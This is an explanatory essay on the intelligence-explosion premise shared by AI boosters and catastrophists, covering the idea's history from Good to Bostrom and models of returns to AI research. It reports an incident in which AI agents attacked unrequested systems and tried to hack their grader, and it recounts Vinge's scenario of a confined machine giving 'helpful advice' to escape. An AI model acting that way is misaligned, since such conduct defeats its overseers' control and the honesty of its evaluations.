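# Shared assumptions between AI boosters and AI catastrophists

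## The two camps and the idea they are said to share

AI boosters and AI catastrophists are the two most vocal groups in the public debate about AI. Boosters expect advanced AI to bring very large benefits or profits and want companies to build it quickly. Catastrophists take seriously the possibility that AI will kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Journalists tend to call the two groups "accelerationists" and "doomers", though many people called doomers reject the label.

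The two camps usually oppose each other on policy, but people in both often share the premise that AI will soon do the research that improves AI, and that progress will then speed up sharply. If that is right, boosters and catastrophists differ mainly over whether humans can control the result. Both disagree with sceptics, who may be hopeful or worried about AI but doubt that it will transform the world within years.

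### The terms of the argument

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This is a feedback loop, like the one that forms when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint noise, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks up the louder version, until within a second or two the room fills with a howl. If the microphone is moved farther away, each pass comes back fainter and the noise dies out. Even when the howl does build, the amplifier's power limits how loud it can get.

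An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion, and much of the dispute between believers and sceptics is about whether its gains will build on each other or fade. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan and colleagues describe how an explosion could happen. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Because a computer can run many copies of an AI system at once, automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These would help build better AI systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues think this feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or less. They note that extra research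 labour brings diminishing returns and that some tasks are hard to automate, but they think preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome both obstacles.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year, and a slow one lasts many years. The difference matters to anyone who has to respond. For example, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law can do so during a slow takeoff but not during a fast one.

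Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. It is a separate issue from how fast AI takes off, because a slow takeoff can still end in an unaligned superintelligence, and a badly aligned system can do damage without any takeoff.

### The quarrel of autumn 2026

The essay that set off the quarrel raised both worries, about speed and about alignment. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models). In mid-September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems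 that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

Two of Amodei's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), but President Trump did not. On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speaker. Trump told the audience, "The whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

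Huang became the season's most prominent booster. A week later he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). But he was less sweeping than Trump. At the same conference he praised an Anthropic whistleblower for "great courage" and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel it is out of their control. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide to the camps published by eNCA, groups him with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, whose circle opposes regulation and calls its opponents a well-financed doomsday "cult". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, makes the narrower complaint that small companies cannot absorb the cost of safety rules.

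The catastrophists include Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, a computing prize, for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20 per cent.

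In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) quotes Huang's best-known reply to Hinton's number, "Enough predictions", from a podcast interview. Huang objected that the estimate had no grounding in science. Hinton had already told CNN that such figures amount to a "wild guess", so the two men are closer on this point than they sound. But the objection also applies to a probability of zero, which is a prediction too and needs more evidence than 10 per cent does, because it leaves no room for being wrong.

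Several of the most influential people fit neither camp. AFP presented Amodei as the leading doomer inside the industry, an odd label for someone who believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to the September essay, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", then asked for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Altman said in a podcast released on 6 December that humanity stands "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Altman, a self-described "natural-born tech accelerationist", also asked in the podcast for limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) lists nanobots and a space elevator among the inventions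 he expects. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok that the singularity has already begun (*Import AI 477*, Clark, 2026). He focused mostly on how humanity could share the benefits if it shows foresight and restraint.

Some people fit neither camp. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is hard to place. AFP listed him with the accelerationists because he dismisses warnings of extinction, but he does so out of scepticism about the technology. *AI's "No Fate" Future* (Siegler, 2026) explains that he thinks language models are useful but too rudimentary to reach human-level general intelligence. Siegler's own view of the dispute is that "no one actually knows". Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting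 the competitors write the rules. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but argues that talk of superintelligence, as saviour or as threat, draws attention away from who is responsible for what AI does.

### One view in three parts

The fullest short statement of the supposedly shared premise comes from the philosopher Dan Williams. In November Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, set out what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" as three claims, and observed that each of them joins a view about where AI is heading to a view about speed and scale. Pulled apart along that seam, the claims look like this:

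| Claim | Direction | Speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent recursive self-improvement | AI takes over the work of building better AI | It does most of that work within a few years, and progress then speeds up dramatically |
| Imminent superintelligence | AI surpasses the most capable humans | It does so quickly, by a wide margin, at virtually every mental task |
| Imminent transformation | AI changes how people live | Radical change follows very shortly, perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade |

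A person can accept everything in the middle column and nothing in the right-hand one. Williams calls roughly this position responsible scepticism. He finds it in the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the policy researcher Séb Krier, and he broadly shares it. He thinks the best sceptical arguments could at most show that the believers are wrong about speed and scale, not direction, and that these arguments don't refute the believers' claims about speed.

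The three claims also form a chain, since the self-improvement in the first is supposed to produce the superintelligence in the second, which is supposed to produce the transformation in the third. The whole chain can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Someone who gives the first claim a 70 per cent chance, and each later claim a 70 per cent chance if the one before it comes true, should put the whole sequence at about 34 per cent. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts most of the chain and expects superintelligence by 2030, though he concedes that this is "a wild claim". In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on whether an intelligence explosion is near, and that he is increasingly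 sceptical that this is the right thing to discuss.

Williams attributes the perspective to many people who work on AI and AI safety, and to two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists set out to improve human reasoning and have long worried about AI. The effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Williams does not attribute the perspective to boosters in general, so whether they share it needs to be tested.

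The idea of one premise with two possible endings looks about right for the laboratories' leaders and the people who warn against them. Hinton and his fellow catastrophist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the GovAI paper with, among others, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper describes how an intelligence explosion could happen, and its possible results include both unprecedented breakthroughs in science and industry and an irreversible loss of human control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), likewise lists both AI takeover and abundance among the challenges that the explosion would bring.

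It looks much less right for Huang. He talks freely about recursive self-improvement, but he means a set of reasonable engineering methods, including reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic training data. *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the Los Angeles conference, reports his complaint that some people have "weaponised" the term to suggest a technology spiralling out of control. Huang argues that a company may use such methods in-house but must test the product before releasing it, as with any other product. He even says that superintelligence has arrived, though only in narrow fields such as driving. Huang uses the catastrophists' vocabulary without sharing their forecast, and a booster can expect enormous profits from AI that stays under control.

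### Three meanings of "shared"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "shared", which can refer to a belief, an interest or an ancestry.

Two people share a belief if both would agree with the same claims, here Williams's three, with roughly the same speed in mind. Public statements are the natural evidence for this but, as Huang's example shows, people may use the same phrase to make different forecasts.

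Two people share an interest if both gain when the public accepts the belief, whether or not either of them holds it. That autumn, people on all sides accused others of having such an interest. Huang said of AI leaders who publish doomsday warnings that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", a remark Hong (2026) used as a headline. Andreessen's circle says that doomers are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Karpf, who has no stake in either camp, pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slower race while winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. These accusations don't show that the belief is false or that the people who profess it are insincere, and Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. Not everyone who profits from AI shares the interest, either. Nvidia has an enormous stake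 in AI's continued success, yet Huang, its chief executive, spent September attacking the forecasts.

Two people share an ancestry if they took the idea from the same sources, even if they drew opposite lessons from it. Siegler traces current fears in the AI laboratories to the rationalists and, before them, the Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The fear of self-improving machines is older than either group. Smith traces the idea of an intelligence explosion back through Vernor Vinge's novels to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in the 1960s.

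## One origin for both schools, 1965 to 2014

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes in the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

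I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

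"Unquestionably" is too strong a word for Good's argument. A machine that designs machines better than people do can build a better successor, but the definition doesn't determine how much better the successor will be or how long the work will take. Good was also wrong about the timing, since he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

### A promise with a condition attached

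James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote Good's passage usually drop the clause about docility. Without it the passage sounds entirely optimistic, which was never Good's view. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes a 1959 paper in which Good had already described an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that it could lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he warned that an off switch might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion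 of safeguards by 1980.

Late in life Good still expected machines to surpass us, but he had moved from hope to fear. When he received a computing award in 1998, he wrote a biographical note about himself in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat later got a copy from Good's long-time assistant. In the note Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the essay's first line, because competition between nations would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," Good wrote. The passage about the machines is only a few sentences long.

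Other people had similar ideas before Good. The novelist Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann described automata that build more complex automata in a process that "can become explosive". Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and take control. Apart from the resemblance, there is no evidence that Butler or von Neumann influenced Good. Turing is the most likely influence of the three, because he and Good used to talk about intelligent machines during the war. But Good told an interviewer in 1996 that he wrote the essay after studying artificial neural networks. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise simple patterns.

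### From a prediction to a movement

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes Good's passage, including the docility clause, then complains that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics in San Diego and wrote science fiction, prepared the paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a "singularity" and noted that von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, though apparently with ordinary technological progress in mind.

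Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that it might never arrive. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

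Vinge's most lasting addition was an argument that nobody could stop or contain the machines. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed physically confining superhuman machines or binding them with rules. Vinge compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. He thought laws would fail for the same reason, since a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

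A reader who accepts this can despair or try to get there first. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose hardware estimates Vinge used, took the second course in 1988. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec concedes that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but argues for rushing towards them anyway, because a culture that stands still will eventually meet a virus or an asteroid it cannot handle. Vinge's 1993 paper lists both the physical extinction of humanity and a golden age with something close to immortality among the possible outcomes. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, his notes for a conference, he called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon" and added that it could itself be catastrophic.

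The extropians turned this speculation into a cause. Critics of the AI industry have since grouped them with other movements under the label TESCREAL. The extropians' mailing list opened in 1991, and Muehlhauser credits it with many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed in public. It is hard to check who influenced whom, because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. But there is firm evidence that the circle read Vinge. In the late 1990s, Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, collected comments on Vinge's Singularity, including one by Bostrom.

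On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then 17 and later a catastrophist, sent the list a message announcing his web essay "Staring into the Singularity" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). The essay offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

A later version, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, opens by asking what happens to the two-year doubling of computing speeds "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". The answer is a short sum. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

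2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing speed would become infinite after four years unless physical limits intervened. This calculation works only if every doubling needs the same amount of thought. It is memorable, though, and it appealed to people who never came to share Yudkowsky's later fears. In 2023 the programmer George Hotz listed the essay among five links that had shaped his thinking, and the same year he argued against those fears in a public debate with Yudkowsky.

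The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), he predicted 20,000 years' worth of technological progress in the twenty-first century and put the Singularity in 2045. He was much more confident than Vinge that humans would stay in control. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful to heaven.

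Kurzweil knew Vinge's paper, since his website reprinted it as *What is the Singularity?* His connection to Yudkowsky is weaker than it looks. The journalist John Horgan assumed that Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple when he interviewed him in 2008, and admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview went badly as a result. The dates are also evidence against that assumption, since Yudkowsky was writing about the Singularity nine years before Kurzweil's book came out.

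### An institute that changed its purpose

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a programme for reaching the Singularity and proposed an institution to carry it out. He later added a note that the Singularity Institute had started in July 2000 and had made much of the plan obsolete. Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Institute with him and provided its first funding. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became its best-known donor later in the decade.

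Accounts of the Institute's original purpose differ. Burden and colleagues say that its mission was to build safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky has recalled that until about 2000 safety played no part in his strategy, and he wanted any superintelligence, by any method, as soon as possible. He had reasoned that if true moral values exist, a superintelligence would discover them, and if they don't, nothing of value could be lost. The two accounts are compatible if safety entered the plan around the time of the founding. He had certainly taken it up by 2001, when his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out a design for a benevolent AI. Even then he treated benevolence as an extra feature and meant to start writing code once the Institute could pay for it.

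Yudkowsky's real break came in late 2002, when, as he describes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw what it would have done if anyone had managed to build it. He had no working code, but refused to take comfort from that. He compared his plan to building a gun, loading it, putting it to his head and pulling the trigger. "In that moment of realization, my childhood technophilia finally broke," he wrote. He concluded that nobody should go ahead until they knew it was safe, and that being more careful than one's rivals was no protection if the problem was too hard for all of them.

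This is a memoir, written six years after the event by someone who was by then teaching others how to change their minds, but documents from before and after the event support it. In 1996 he was urging people to hurry. By 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) stated that the Institute aimed to "reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". The explosion remained part of his thinking after he changed his mind, and it became more important, because a careless design is much more dangerous if there is no time to correct it.

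The near-certainty of doom came later. In 2010 the Institute said it was not its job to predict whether the explosion would go well or badly. By 2025 Yudkowsky put the odds that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 per cent, Sigal Samuel reported in the Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. But he told Samuel that he still wanted an aligned superintelligence one day, to help humanity settle other solar systems before the sun dies. He said there was "literally nothing else our species can bet on" for reaching the galaxies. He still has the goal he had as a young extropian, though he thinks nobody knows how to solve the engineering problem of aligning a superintelligence.

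In the years between, the Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where both optimists and worriers spoke. The speakers at the first, held at Stanford University in 2006, included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who did not want any kind of Singularity. The Summits also connected people who had ideas with investors. The founders of DeepMind got to know Thiel at the 2010 Summit, and he became one of their first investors.

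The arrangement ended in 2012. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The worriers kept the research but left the conference and the word "singularity" to the optimists.

### The first argument about speed

Until November 2008, the circle had argued mostly about how the intelligence explosion would end. That month Hanson and Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, began to argue about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. They nicknamed this scenario "foom". Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

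Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools help improve tools and that such loops contribute to growth. But he counted at most three bursts of this kind in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that UberTool was about to start another one by itself.

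Hanson then gave a real example, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could pull far ahead of everyone else, this one should have. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought the team failed because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked about the scenario in which a small team of AI minds takes over the world, "But what makes that scenario reasonable if the UberTool scenario is not?"

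Yudkowsky replied that a takeover of this kind had happened before, when human brains appeared and our species came to dominate the others. He thought Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, because the team had better software but still had the same brains. An AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to make further improvements. Hanson answered that he could not see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage over time than human teams with good tools.

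Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the length of their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A leader pulls away when success depends on a few crucial design choices and early wins make later ones easier, but rivals can keep up by copying what works when success depends on many small choices and information leaks. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own, chiefly how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. They disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

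Hanson also thought the whole economy might one day grow far faster than it does now, driven by computer emulations of human brains. But he denied that this growth would be local, with one project leaving everyone else behind. If he is right, no single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all its rivals, and the goals of any one machine matter much less. A person can therefore expect much faster growth and still reject Yudkowsky's reason for fear.

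Neither man had good evidence. Each had a single example to point to: Engelbart, whose loop ran at the speed of human engineers, and the human brain, which took millions of years to evolve. To make the question easier to settle, Yudkowsky (2013) later proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each side write down how much extra intelligence it expects from each further investment in improving intelligence, so that the historical record could prove somebody wrong.

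### The idea reaches executives and donors

Bostrom had by then moved the discussion to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and where Hanson was a research associate. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* quotes Good's passage in its first chapter, again with the condition about docility, so the idea can be traced in writing from 1965 to 2014 without a gap.

Bostrom was closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson on the speed of takeoff. The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom thought it highly likely that takeoff would last between minutes and a few years. In one model in Bostrom's book, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad objects that fast growth often levels off. His example is a well-known 1960 model, which implied that the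 world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had.

The book impressed people the mailing lists had never reached. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and newspapers covered it widely. Miles Brundage, who later led policy research at OpenAI, reviewed it for the journal *Futures*. Brundage (2015) called it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything earlier on the subject, and a must-read for anyone interested in humanity's long-term future.

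The book's effect is less certain. Burden and colleagues say only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the surge of research and funding that followed. Their caution is sensible because neural networks had begun to improve rapidly in 2012, which gave donors another reason to take an interest in AI at about the same time. Thorstad is more confident about the effect of the tradition as a whole. He says belief in a coming singularity helped move effective altruists' money away from global health and development and towards preventing existential catastrophe, including one caused by self-improving AI.

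## What self-improvement must do for progress to run away

Whether progress could run away as it does in Yudkowsky's sum from 2001 depends on quantities that people can try to measure, and several researchers now have. The premise that AI will soon improve itself and then race ahead combines four claims:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. The results of that research make AI better at research.
3. This feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
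4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power or the time experiments take, holds the process back.

Few people now dispute that AI can do some AI research. GovAI cites, among other figures, Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Some improvements in AI also clearly help with further research. Software that runs the same model on half the chips doubles the number of AI researchers a company can deploy, whereas a more natural speaking voice makes a chatbot easier to sell but does nothing for research.

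Feedback of this kind is common, though, and usually harmless. For decades, better chips have powered better chip-design tools without progress running away. The dispute is mostly about the last two claims.

### A model in one equation

The usual way to compare feedback with difficulty borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the research effort going into it:

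dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves, and β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If β is zero, a team of fixed size can keep improving the software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the same team's percentage improvement shrinks each year, and it shrinks faster when β is larger.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. In this model r = 1/β, because A^β is proportional to that total.

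Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R = A in suitable units. The percentage growth rate of A is then A^(1−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months, and the endless series of doublings adds up to about 41 months, when A becomes infinite in theory. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months, and progress is fast but steady. If r is 0.7, the first three doublings take 12, 16 and 22 months, and the feedback fades even though AI is still doing all the work.

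Small errors in r change the whole forecast because they compound. At r = 1.1 the second doubling takes 11.3 months, and at r = 0.9 it takes 13. The two cases would be hard to tell apart by timing that doubling. Yet after a little over 16 years, software improvement has become infinite in the first case, while in the second it has reached just under 2,000-fold and is still slowing down.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Any real process has a limit, and r must fall below 1 as the process approaches it. The model is useful for asking whether progress would speed up before then, and for how long.

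### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the number of times software efficiency has doubled in a field by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period. Software becomes more efficient when it needs less computing to reach a fixed standard. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses data from computer vision. The newest estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), compares efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in laboratory staff of about 2.4-fold a year. That paper also reproduces an older figure by Erdil and colleagues from computer chess.

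The last column of the table puts each central figure into the model above, again with a first doubling of 12 months.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 years |
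| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 years |

Four of the five central figures are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values below it. The data are also poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. GovAI adds that laboratories were buying far more computing power during those years, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from chips, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would make r higher.

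It is also unclear what A should measure. If A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of AI researchers who never become more capable. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would achieve little.

Tadepalli splits progress into efficiency and capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress runs away only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers must cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

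Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli stresses, this figure is not the probability of an explosion. It does show that the evidence so far cannot settle the question. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

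GovAI calculated that, using the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates and starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about 17 months. This assumes that AI does all the research, r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

That calculation uses a fuller equation, in which R is raised to the power λ and r = λ/β. Economists usually set λ at 1 or less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. GovAI sets it at 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That would still be startling, but it shows that the result depends on more than r.

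### Chips and experiments

The simple model counts only thinking as research effort, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers will be waiting for chips.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at a frontier laboratory. Under a standard economic assumption, multiplying the researchers without adding chips then yields only a third of the usual benefit. This cuts each of their estimates of r by two-thirds, to below 1. Even the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

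How much a shortage of chips would limit self-improvement depends on how well extra thinking can replace them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that software alone could produce an explosion if thinking replaces chips easily enough to pass a threshold. Otherwise, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and progress could run away only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed team of humans could also have set off an explosion. The data don't settle which case holds. GovAI interprets them as ruling out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

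Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if small experiments are informative about large models. It helps much less if experiments must be near full scale, because the same algorithms also let companies train larger models, so the experiments must grow too.

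Software progress can speed up greatly even if limited computing power keeps it from running away. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* takes a common formula in which chips limit research and adds an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers. Progress becomes about 30 times as fast and then stops accelerating. At that speed, ten years of software progress would take four months.

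Experiments take time as well as chips, and greater intelligence doesn't shorten a given test. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a searcher that tests one hypothesis after another. A searcher that always chose the best available test finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took 100 times as long, as in a physical laboratory. Luuk concedes that this limit is weaker for purely digital work, and most AI research is digital. But training a new frontier model still takes about three months.

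### The time round the loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much such delays matter. The equation above treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain took effect immediately. In practice, gains come in rounds. AI helps design a successor, a company trains it, and the successor starts work only after that. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the length of a round the generation time.

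If every round takes at least a month, at most 60 rounds fit into five years. Each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity in that time, however large the gains are. The curve can approach a vertical line, or vertical asymptote, only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink quickly towards zero.

Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on shrink quickly enough because they add up to two years, but the sum of rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. The size of the gains matters much less. If the rounds keep halving, adding a single unit to A each time is enough to reach infinity in a finite time, but if they shrink too slowly, even gains that grow astronomically from one round to the next are not enough. Yudkowsky's rounds halve each time, so they shrink quickly enough. Ord traces the same sum back to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders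 of AI, in 1985.

When r = 2, the fifth doubling would take three months, about as long as a training run today. Software might more than double with each later training run, so progress could keep accelerating for a while, but the series cannot finish at 41 months unless training times shrink towards zero.

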